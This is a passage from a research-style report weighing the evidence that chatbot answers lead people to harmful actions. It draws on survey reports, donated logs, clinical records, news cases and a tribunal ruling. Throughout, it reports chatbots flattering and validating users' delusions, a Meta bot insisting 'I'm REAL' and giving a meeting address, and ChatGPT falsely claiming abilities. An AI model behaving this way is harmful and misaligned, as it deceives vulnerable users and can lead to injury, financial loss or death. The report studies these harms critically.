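They describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection". Signal detection is familiar from drug safety, where regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. A cluster of similar reports is a reason to investigate a drug, even when nobody knows how many people took it without side effects.

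### First-hand and second-hand reports

The two groups of reports differ greatly on some points and hardly at all on others.

| What the raters found | First-hand reports | Second-hand reports | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | not given |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 0.57 |
| Divorce | 0% | 12.2% | 0.56 |
| Financial loss | 6.3% | 12.2% | 0.55 |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% | not given |
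| Loss of home | 9.5% | 8.9% | 0.63 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | 0.74 |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | 0.44 |

The first-hand and second-hand reports in the table mostly describe different kinds of people, so they are not two versions of the same events. The median age was 30 in the first-hand reports and 38 in the second-hand ones. Twelve of the people who wrote about themselves were under 18, compared with one of those described by someone else. Morrin and colleagues point out that second-hand reports may also involve more severe cases. All four deaths by suicide were necessarily reported second-hand.

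The wording of the form probably explains part of the gap. Relatives and friends had to answer a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and could then report this again by ticking "Isolation" in a list of harms. Direct questions tend to produce more positive answers than an open request to describe what happened. Leaving a question out also affected the figures. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appear in 55 per cent of first-hand reports but only 9 per cent of second-hand ones, for which the form had no question about them.

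Some of the gap may be real. People in the middle of a delusion often don't recognise it, and the raters found this loss of insight in 60 per cent of second-hand reports but 22 per cent of first-hand ones. Someone who believes he is about to announce a great discovery may not describe himself as isolated, even when his wife would describe him that way.

Users, however, are more likely than their relatives to report that the chatbot validated their beliefs, and far more likely to report that it encouraged harm. They have read the messages, which their relatives usually haven't. If the office worker's sister filled in the form, she could describe his resignation and his debts but would have to guess what the chatbot had told him. He could quote the chatbot but might not mention the debts. Connecting a false claim to an action requires both the user's and a relative's account of the same case,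 and the collection doesn't pair them.

Hospital admission and loss of a home appear about equally often in both groups. These are definite events that a user and a relative would probably describe the same way.

### Losing a job and leaving one

The second-hand form has tick-boxes for "Loss of Job", "Financial Loss", "Loss of Home" and "Divorce". These boxes record outcomes without showing who made the decision. "Loss of Job" would be ticked both for a man who resigned to work on a theory of physics that a chatbot had praised and for a man whose employer dismissed him after three weeks of sleepless nights and missed shifts.

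The distinction may not matter much to someone studying harm in general, because both men lost their income. But only the first man took an action that could rest on a false claim. The second may have lost his job because he used the chatbot all night, whatever it told him. The 31 cases of job loss are therefore not all cases of "I quit my job", and the published data can't be divided into resignations and dismissals.

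The other boxes combine decisions and consequences in the same way. A financial loss might be a hospital bill or money the user invested in an invention. A divorce may be the spouse's decision. The form also has an open question about how the person's behaviour or emotions changed, and some of the answers probably describe decisions, but Morrin and colleagues didn't code them separately. It would also help to ask whether the person resigned or was dismissed, and what the chatbot had told them about the job beforehand.

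Even the number of people who could have lost a job is uncertain. The raters found that 47 of the 185 reports mentioned current employment and six mentioned unemployment. For more than half of the reports, readers can't tell whether the person had a job.

### Nineteen donated chat logs

A chat log fills one of these gaps because it contains what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led by researchers at Stanford University, covers the logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants volunteered their logs through an online survey. Others gave them to the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details before passing them on. Journalists who had investigated some of the cases also referred people to the researchers.

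The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, logs they couldn't process and logs that didn't appear to show delusions. The last exclusion makes sense for a study of how delusional conversations unfold, but it means that all 19 logs show delusions because the researchers chose them that way. A few people's logs also dominate the collection, and one contains 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total.

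The researchers wrote a codebook of 28 labels to describe the messages. They began with themes they had noticed while reading and added others from psychiatric questionnaires and diagnostic manuals. The labels for the chatbot's messages include claiming to be sentient and dismissing evidence against the user's idea. Those for the user's messages include endorsing a delusion and expressing romantic interest in the chatbot.

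None of the 28 labels covers reported actions. The labels for suicidal and violent thoughts require a present or future intention, so they wouldn't apply to a user who wrote that he had already hit somebody. Sharma and colleagues' search accepted completed actions but not plans, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a label as present if the score reached 7, or 9 for some labels, including those about self-harm and violence. Three earlier messages are often enough to recognise a declaration of love, but would be too few to connect "I sent it" with advice the chatbot had given 200 messages earlier.

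The researchers checked the labels against human judgement more thoroughly than Sharma and colleagues could check theirs. Three people independently judged each of 560 test cases, half of them chosen because the model had flagged the message. The model's labels matched the human majority's moderately well (kappa 0.57), about as well as the people agreed with each other. The majority confirmed 183 of the 299 messages the model flagged, a precision of 61 per cent.

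Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged under the two most sensitive labels. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. Even with detailed instructions, a capable model can often misread a single message.

### What the users did

The evidence about actions comes from short summaries the researchers wrote for each participant. One user thought he had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third tried to found a church. One user wrote "I'm going to stop paying the corporation", referring to the company that supposedly kept the chatbot enslaved. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

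Several of these are planned actions. The summary doesn't mention whether any space agency received a letter, and the user may have kept his subscription. In its news item about the study, Stanford University (2026) writes that the conversations led some people to take "real-world, dangerous actions". The paper is more cautious. It describes its results as correlations and calls for research that could show a causal link to harm.

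Some of the events have more support than the user's word, because the journalists who referred participants had investigated the real-life events described in those participants' logs and corroborated them in their reporting. However, the paper doesn't list which actions the journalists confirmed or how.

Interviews give a fuller picture of what people did away from the chatbot. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who believed they had been through such a spiral. Some had publicised work they had done with the chatbot, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Participants also described losing sleep and money and having strained relationships. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, according to the team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), which is long enough to ask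 someone why they had pursued a patent and who else had encouraged them.

But the interviews do not independently confirm the logs. Many interviewees also donated logs to the other Stanford study. The Human Line Project supplied some of those logs and all of Morrin and colleagues' reports. The same person could appear in all three studies, so adding up the studies' cases could count that person three times.

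### What a log adds to a memory

People recalling a bad episode may forget who first suggested an idea, or may wrongly remember the chatbot encouraging them before they made a decision rather than after. A complete log settles such questions because it preserves the order of the messages.

The order of messages in a chat log is better at ruling out a cause than at proving one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to study whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs. Its statistical model uses the earlier messages from both sides to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. When the researchers refitted the model without any influence from the chatbot on the user, it described the logs much less well. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help to predict whether the user will endorse a delusion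 next, even after allowing for what the user has already written.

Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect had a half-life of only about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, with a half-life of about 0.8 turns. This is consistent with users introducing new false ideas and chatbots helping to sustain them.

This kind of prediction is called *Granger causality*, which Mehta and colleagues explain is weaker than ordinary causation. Something outside the log could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. For example, a user who hasn't slept for three nights may write strange messages that draw strange replies, then write even stranger ones because he stays awake for a fourth. The model can't account for the lack of sleep. It also predicts what users write, so it doesn't estimate whether the chatbot made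 anyone resign or spend money.

Logs can also be incomplete, because people may use several chatbots, delete conversations or donate only part of their history. Eight of the 19 logs lacked the dates needed to work out how long they covered, which makes them hard to match with a bank statement or a resignation letter. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT's export stores the alternatives as branches, and the researchers kept only one branch for analysis. If a user read a false claim, acted on it and later asked for a different reply, the claim could be missing from the branch the researchers studied.

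### Danish psychiatric records

Patient records include people who never joined a support group. A team led by the Danish researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched about 10.7 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

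Two of the researchers then independently read the notes for descriptions compatible with a potentially harmful effect on the patient's mental health, and discussed any disagreements. Their instructions gave examples, such as a chatbot that stimulates a delusion or is the object of one, or a patient who asks a chatbot about methods of suicide. They found such descriptions for 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

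This test is much looser than asking whether a patient relied on a false claim. A patient who asks about suicide methods counts even if the chatbot refuses to answer. A patient whose delusion is about ChatGPT also counts, although he might have had a delusion about television if chatbots didn't exist. The researchers didn't have transcripts of the conversations, and they published no count of actions. They say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened if these patients hadn't used a chatbot.

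The 38 cases among 53,974 psychiatric patients, about one in 1,400, are not a reliable rate of harm from chatbots, because clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Claude or Gemini. *New research*, Aarhus University's statement about the study, reports a clear rise over time in notes that mention potentially harmful use. The rise could come from growing use of chatbots, clinicians' growing interest in them, or both.

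The records do have two advantages over the support group's reports. Clinicians wrote the notes during treatment, before the study began, so they were not responding to a request for stories of harm. The same search also found harmless and helpful uses, which a form for reporting harm would not have collected. The notes described apparently constructive use for mental health, such as company when lonely, for 32 patients, and help with practical tasks for 20.

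A clinical note can include actions that were reported to the doctor but not confirmed. If a doctor writes that a patient "stopped his tablets after asking ChatGPT", the note shows only that someone told the doctor this. A blood test could show whether the drug was still in his body.

### Posts on Reddit

Public posts are easier to collect than chat logs or medical notes but harder to check. For *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) gathered 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using search terms related to flattery and excessive agreement. In one comment, a user describes a friend who thinks her work with ChatGPT will change the world, and who has withdrawn from her social circle, quit her job and returned to substance abuse.

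Unlike the support group's tick-box, the comment makes clear that the friend chose to leave, but it gives no reason. She may have resigned to spend more time on the project, or because of the drugs, or she may have become absorbed in ChatGPT after leaving, when she had nothing else to do. Readers can't easily trace the case to find out, because Noshin and Sultana protected the people involved by paraphrasing the quotations and checking that a Google search wouldn't lead back to the originals.

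In another comment, even the use of a chatbot is a guess. The writer is "nearly certain" that a cousin's former partner is getting legal advice from a language model, and says he is spending more and more on a custody case he keeps losing.

Posts can also show actions that people avoided. One user says ChatGPT agreed with every suspicion he had about a colleague. He later realised that he had been reading too much into things and that following its advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. Collections of harm reports almost never include cases like this, in which someone received an unfounded claim and didn't act on it.

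### What selection does to the figures

People don't enter these collections at random, which can make a harm look more common than it is. In an invented example, a chatbot supports a false belief in 10,000 people, and 500 of them lose their jobs. One in ten of those 500 fills in a form, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. The collection contains 50 people who lost a job and 95 who didn't. Job loss appears in 34 per cent of the reports, although it happened to 5 per cent of the people.

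Harm could also be underreported, because people who have lost their job and home may be too ill or ashamed to write to anyone. Without knowing how likely each group is to come forward, nobody can convert the 16.8 per cent in Morrin and colleagues' reports into a rate among chatbot users.

Selection also makes trends harder to interpret. Among the 86 reports with a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that more people were using chatbots by then. They add that in April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained a memory across conversations. But the form opened in August 2025, so people with recent trouble may have been the most likely to find it.

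The collections provide even less evidence about causes. To estimate how often false encouragement makes people resign, a researcher would need data on people who received it and kept their jobs, as well as people who resigned without it. The support group's form instead invites reports from people who have already connected a harm with a chatbot, and its second-hand version includes the question "What is the type of harm caused?" *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* urges companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases too, including worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. Such data could supply part of the missing comparison.

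Selection bias matters little, however, when the aim is to find out what kinds of action occur. A single well-confirmed case is enough to show that someone has applied for a patent on a worthless invention after a chatbot praised it. Researchers who search ordinary transcripts for phrases such as "I booked the flight" and "I quit my job" could use these cases to add others, such as "I filed the patent" or "I wrote to the space agency".

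The long logs also show how an action can follow from many conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess the safety of chatbots, describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A chatbot may praise someone's invention for a month before he mentions, in a new conversation, that he has filed the patent. A search that treats each conversation separately, as Sharma and colleagues' did, could find the mention of the patent but miss the earlier praise.

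## Single cases reported by journalists and doctors

A reporter or doctor who follows up a single case can look for evidence that a chat log or web form doesn't contain, such as a blood test, a death certificate or a relative's account of the same day. Five well-known cases show that this evidence is usually uneven. One has excellent proof that a man acted but no record of what the chatbot told him. In another, the transcript is complete but the loss is uncertain.

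### Trips that went wrong

In September 2025 the BBC reported that a chatbot had sent two tourists in the Peruvian Andes towards the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. A local guide, Gongora Meza, overheard them and corrected them. ZME Science, which retold the story, quotes him as saying they showed him a screenshot, "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives". The chatbot had combined the names of two places that didn't match the description it gave. The pair had already spent nearly $160 to get to a rural road.

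The canyon's invented name is the best evidence in this case, because the two travellers could only have got it from a chatbot or from something that had copied one. If they were on their way there, they believed the canyon existed and acted on that belief, although they might otherwise have gone hiking somewhere else in the region.

All of this depends on one witness, the guide. A blogger who writes as Fialka, in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, describes asking the BBC's reporter how she knew the story was true. The reporter replied that it came from the guide's first-hand experience and that nobody had provided further proof. Fialka wonders whether the guide, who runs a trekking company, wanted publicity, but she has no evidence that he made anything up. Other outlets, including Futurism in *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations*, took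 the story from the BBC, so they add no second witness. The loss was also small, because the guide stopped the tourists before they walked into mountains where a lost hiker may have no phone signal.

The second case closely resembles that of the invented traveller who asked about a visa. According to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, ChatGPT wrongly told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, that he didn't need a visa for Chile, and he missed a conference there. The entry, which a language model wrote from news coverage, places him at "a Chilean airport", although airlines normally stop passengers without a visa before departure.

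The entry gives neither Pollard's question nor ChatGPT's reply. Both matter because visa rules depend on nationality, and someone who asks about Chile without mentioning an Australian passport may get an answer that is right for other people. Pollard also had a conference to attend, so the false answer probably affected only whether he applied for a visa, as with the traveller going to her sister's wedding.

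A similar case shows why the exact question matters. Ata reports in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral* that an airline turned away Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer, before a flight to Puerto Rico. Caldass, in tears, told her followers that she had asked ChatGPT about a visa "and it said no". Spanish tourists don't need a visa for a short visit to a US territory, but they do need an electronic travel authorisation. If she asked only about a visa, ChatGPT's answer was true, but she still couldn't board. View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa* notes that the problem didn't disrupt her travel much, so the loss may have been slight.

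Some travellers make up their minds before they check. A reviewer for Upgraded Points, a travel website, recalls wondering about a visa for Honduras only on the morning of the flight there from Colombia. No other Central American country had required one, so the reviewer assumed that Honduras wouldn't either. A false answer that morning could not have caused the booking, and even a correct one might have come too late to help.

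### An address in New York

The death of Thongbue Wongbandue is much better documented. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes how the 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta created for Messenger. Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied "I'm REAL" and, when he asked where it lived, gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

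On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase and told his wife he was going to visit a friend in the city. She, their daughter and eventually the police failed to dissuade him, but the police got him to carry an AirTag, a small tracking device. His family watched online as he covered about two miles and stopped beside a university car park, where he had fallen while hurrying to catch a train in the dark. He died three days later, and the death certificate lists the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

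The chatbot certainly made the false claim, because the family gave Reuters the whole conversation, which is only about a thousand words long. The tracker and several witnesses confirm the journey. The family also searched his calls and texts for another friend in New York and found no sign of one. This helps to rule out another reason for the trip, and investigators rarely have such evidence.

There is some evidence that he did not believe the claim. The letters "AI" appeared under the chatbot's name, and the conversation began with a notice that AI had generated the messages. But the first few replies pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue tick beside the profile picture suggested that the account was genuine. Wongbandue had also had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. His confusion probably made him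 easier to mislead, but the false claim could still be a cause of the journey, because both may have been necessary.

It is harder to tell what he would have done if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home, which is plausible because he had asked more than once whether it was real. But the plan was partly his own, since the chatbot offered to visit him and he suggested going to see it instead.

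The journey is less closely connected to the death than to the chatbot's claim. The death certificate describes the injury but doesn't explain the fall, and a confused man hurrying in the dark could have fallen on his way to meet a real friend. The chatbot's lie didn't make the ground beside the car park more dangerous, although he would not have been there without the invitation.

### More than fifty reality checks

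Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, gave The New York Times a full export of his ChatGPT conversations. The newspaper's account, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, covers three weeks in May 2025. A question about pi led to 300 hours of conversation, in which ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

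The reporters asked the mathematician Terence Tao to look at the ideas, and neither the formulas nor the computer programs convinced him. Other false claims can be assessed without an expert, such as ChatGPT's statements that it had cracked the encryption and that it could work on the problem while Brooks slept.

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first evening he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it told him that he was "not even remotely crazy". Asking so often is evidence of doubt, but he kept going after each reassurance, which suggests that the answers mattered to him. His reaction to a different answer is stronger evidence that they did. He described the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually said that the story was false, and he stopped believing it.

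His actions were modest. He bought a $20 monthly subscription, wrote to security professionals and government agencies, and called the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. ChatGPT had urged him to warn people and drafted the messages. This connects the conversation to his actions more closely than in most cases, because anyone who had the sent messages could compare them with the drafts. At least one message arrived, since a mathematician at a US agency replied to ask for proof.

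Brooks's loss is less clear. He skipped meals, slept little and neglected his work. He later told Canadian Lawyer (*Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*) that he was on disability leave and that his "whole work year was destroyed". Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing him in the lawsuit, states that he withdrew from his family and "his business". Nolan (2025), in Fortune, also calls him a small-business owner, but according to the Times he had dissolved his recruiting firm during his divorce and had an employer. To calculate his lost income, someone would first have to establish what work he was doing that May.

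People who read parts of the transcript, or who knew Brooks, disagree about the causes. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She thought his cannabis use was significant because the drug can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without such problems. His therapist didn't consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. At the time, his best friend had also encouraged him by text ("You might be onto something!"), a message that would appear in ChatGPT's log only if Brooks had copied it in.

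The Times also tested whether a different chatbot would have behaved better. Its reporters gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash short excerpts from the conversation and asked for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, so switching chatbots halfway through might have made no difference. But Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks described it from the beginning in a new conversation, and that answer helped to end the episode.

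The reporters had a complete log, but at more than 3,000 pages it was too long for them to read in full. They read hundreds of pages and used AI systems to search excerpts and summarise each day's conversation.

### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, appeared in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases. It describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape.

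As he recovered, he told his doctors that he had read about the dangers of table salt, or sodium chloride, and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had instead used sodium bromide bought on the internet. He had read in a conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride.

The blood test showed 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. This confirms that he consumed the chemical, whereas a receipt would have shown only that he bought it.

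The evidence of what the chatbot told the patient is far weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context matters but included no specific health warning. This test shows that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but not what the patient read, since answers vary with the wording of the question and earlier messages, and he may have used a later version.

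The doctors think that the original answer probably concerned another use of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT's statement may have been true, and the patient mistakenly applied it to food. If he had mentioned his diet, the same statement would have been dangerously misleading. Only the missing conversation could show whether he did. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services aren't for diagnosing or treating illness.

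He had also studied nutrition at college and already wanted to avoid chloride when he asked ChatGPT how to do it. Without the chatbot's answer, he would probably have kept looking for a substitute, and nobody knows whether he would have found bromide or something harmless.

| Case | Proof of the claim | Proof of the action | Proof of the loss | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humantay | Screenshot that the guide describes | The guide's account | The guide's account of nearly $160 spent | A wish to hike in the area anyway |
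| Chile | Summary of news coverage | Summary of news coverage | Summary of news coverage | An unclear question; a conference to attend |
| Wongbandue | Complete conversation | Tracker and witnesses | Death certificate | Confusion after a stroke; hurrying in the dark |
| Brooks | Complete export | Drafts in the log; one reply from an agency | Mostly his own account | Cannabis, lack of sleep, an encouraging friend |
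| Bromide | The patient's memory | Blood test | Hospital records | His own plan to avoid chloride |

### How doctors grade suspected drug reactions

Medicine has long had to judge single cases of this kind. A patient takes a new tablet and develops a rash, and nobody can observe whether the rash would have appeared without it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, or UMC, which collects reports of side effects with the World Health Organization (WHO), explains that reactions are rarely specific to one drug and that a diagnostic test usually doesn't exist. Under the WHO-UMC system, an assessor therefore places each case in one of six categories:

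- *Certain*: the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, the patient responds as expected when the drug stops, and the event is a recognised effect of the drug. If necessary, it has also returned on a second exposure.
- *Probable*: the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improves when the drug stops.
- *Possible*: the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
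- *Unlikely*: the timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- *Conditional*: the assessor is waiting for more information.
- *Unassessable*: the information is inadequate or contradictory, and nobody can complete it.

Most suspected reactions are graded "possible" or "probable". UMC adds that no grading system has produced a precise and reliable figure for how likely it is that a drug caused the reaction.

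Assessors can also disagree. When two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 suspected drug reactions using conventional categories, they agreed in only 38 to 63 per cent of cases. In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto devised the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* to make such judgements more consistent. It has ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

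The bromide case contains two causal claims that need separate assessments. The first is that bromide made the man ill, which is the kind of claim the scale is meant to assess. The second is that ChatGPT's answer caused him to replace salt with bromide, and the scale's questions apply to that claim only by analogy.

| Question | Points for yes / no | Did bromide cause the illness? | Did ChatGPT's answer cause the swap? |
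|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | No: 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes: +2 | Yes, by his account: +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping, or with an antidote? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | No counterpart: 0 |
| Did it return on repeating? | +2 / −1 | Not tried: 0 | No counterpart: 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | Unclear: 0 | Yes: −1 |
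| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Not tried: 0 | No counterpart: 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic amount in the body? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | No transcript: 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Unknown: 0 | No counterpart: 0 |
| Had the person reacted similarly before? | +1 / 0 | Unknown: 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | Yes, the blood test: +1 |
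| **Total** | | **6, "probable"** | **2, "possible"** |

The first score doesn't depend much on the doubtful answers. The patient also lacked vitamin B12, which can cause psychiatric symptoms. One assessor might consider that a sufficient explanation and deduct a point, while another might rule it out and add two. The total would be 5 or 8, which is still "probable". He also received an antipsychotic drug, which could explain some of the improvement, but he was still stable without it two weeks after leaving hospital. A "definite" score would require something like a second poisoning, and doctors can rarely justify repeating an exposure.

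The second score depends heavily on the question about other causes. If the doctors could show that the man would never have found bromide without ChatGPT, the score would rise from 2 to 5, and the rating would change from "possible" to "probable". However, the scores have no established meaning for conversations. Naranjo and colleagues designed the scale for controlled trials and registration studies of new medicines, according to LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and the liver.

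The four questions with no counterpart all require an exposure that someone can stop, repeat or vary. A patient can stop taking a tablet, but a traveller who has missed a conference can't undo having relied on the chatbot's answer. Repeating the exposure doesn't help either, because a traveller misled about a visa will probably check the rules next time. A placebo would mean giving the same person a harmless answer on the same occasion, which is impossible, and a single answer has no dose to vary.

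Long conversations are more like a drug because the exposure lasts for weeks. Brooks lost his false belief soon after Gemini contradicted ChatGPT. This resembles improvement after an antidote, for which the scale gives a point. But the experts he wrote to had already failed to reply for several weeks, which may have weakened his belief before Gemini contradicted it.

A case from San Francisco shows that repeated exposure can also mislead. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who had come to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Unlike the doctors in the bromide case, they read her chat logs. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also told her "You're not crazy" and claimed that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. She recovered in hospital, went back to using ChatGPT, and became psychotic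 again three months later.

On the Naranjo scale, a reaction that returns when exposure resumes scores two points. But Ms. A had also stopped taking her antipsychotic drug, restarted a prescription stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. Her second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT clearly helped her first delusions form, but they think the second episode supports the view that its role might be "more coincidental than causal".

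A single case, even a well-graded one, is rarely enough for a safety signal, so UMC examines similar reports as a group. It uses criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965, such as whether different observers find the same association and whether a larger dose has a larger effect.

### How incident databases attribute harm

Databases of AI incidents collect many single cases, but their totals aren't a reliable measure of how often chatbots cause harm. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles. A language model generates a summary of each event and an explanation of why it is labelled an incident or hazard. The OECD marks these explanations as AI-generated and warns that they don't represent its official views.

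The model compares each article with the OECD's definition of an incident, but its justifications don't refer to any evidence beyond the coverage. In the Chile case, it concluded that ChatGPT's false information "directly caused" the airport to block Pollard's journey, but didn't discuss what he had asked or whether he had checked elsewhere.

The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot*, the entry on Wongbandue, groups more than thirty articles about his death, each with its own justification written by the model. Some justifications state that the chatbot led to the death "directly" and others "indirectly", although all of them concern the same fall. The definition covers both, so the label is the same either way. One justification states that "Meta denies direct causation", but Horwitz reports that Meta declined to comment on the death.

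The entry on Brooks, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man*, contains a more serious mistake. One justification lists "institutionalization" as a consequence of his conversations, but the Times's account of Brooks includes no hospital stay. The Times had mentioned institutionalisation, divorce and death as outcomes for people in general who had delusional conversations with chatbots. Another justification lists divorce among the harms, although Brooks divorced before the episode. A researcher who relied on these justifications would count two harms that the reporting doesn't support.

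Many of the thirty articles about Wongbandue retell the Reuters investigation, and some reuse its headline, so their number mostly shows how widely the story spread, not how many sources confirmed it independently. Grouping the articles into one entry avoids counting each as a separate death, but it doesn't always work. When Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize in May 2026 for its reporting on Meta, the monitor created a second entry, *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), which lists a death among its harms and refers to "a cognitively disabled man". The prize was for a year's reporting on scams and AI manipulation (Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), but anyone who adds up the monitor's fatal incidents could count Wongbandue twice.

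The AI Incident Database, a separate project, collects submitted reports and links them to numbered incidents. It covers alleged harms in which an AI system may have played a part, so an entry isn't a finding that the system was responsible. The titles often make this clear. The bromide case is Incident 1166, "ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute". Its five reports, including the doctors' own article, all concern one patient, so counting reports instead of incidents would overstate the number of patients.

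A single incident number can also cover several people, and a count of incidents then counts them together as one case, the same as the man with the bromide. Incident 1106 has one report, The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), which describes several users with very different outcomes. Eugene Torres, an accountant, stopped taking two medicines and took more ketamine on ChatGPT's instructions. Police charged a woman with assaulting her husband after the couple fought over her use of the chatbot. Alexander Taylor, who had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, came to believe that OpenAI had killed an AI entity he loved, and police shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife.

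The people who run these two databases don't hear evidence from both sides, whereas the tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute over an airline chatbot's false answer. Researchers also can't simply add the databases' totals to those from other collections, because someone like Brooks could appear in the OECD's monitor, in a lawsuit and among the Human Line Project's reports.

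## What courts accept as proof of reliance

A court has to decide doubtful cases that a journalist or doctor could leave open, and each side has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's evidence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia had to judge whether a customer had booked two flights because of a chatbot's false answer.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had to leave immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline didn't accept applications made after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare both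 ways, applied for a partial refund and didn't get one.

Moffatt then claimed 880 Canadian dollars at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case for the tribunal from documents, without an oral hearing. He treated it as a claim of *negligent misrepresentation*, in which a careless false statement causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Moffatt had to show that five things were more likely than not:

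1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The reliance resulted in damages.

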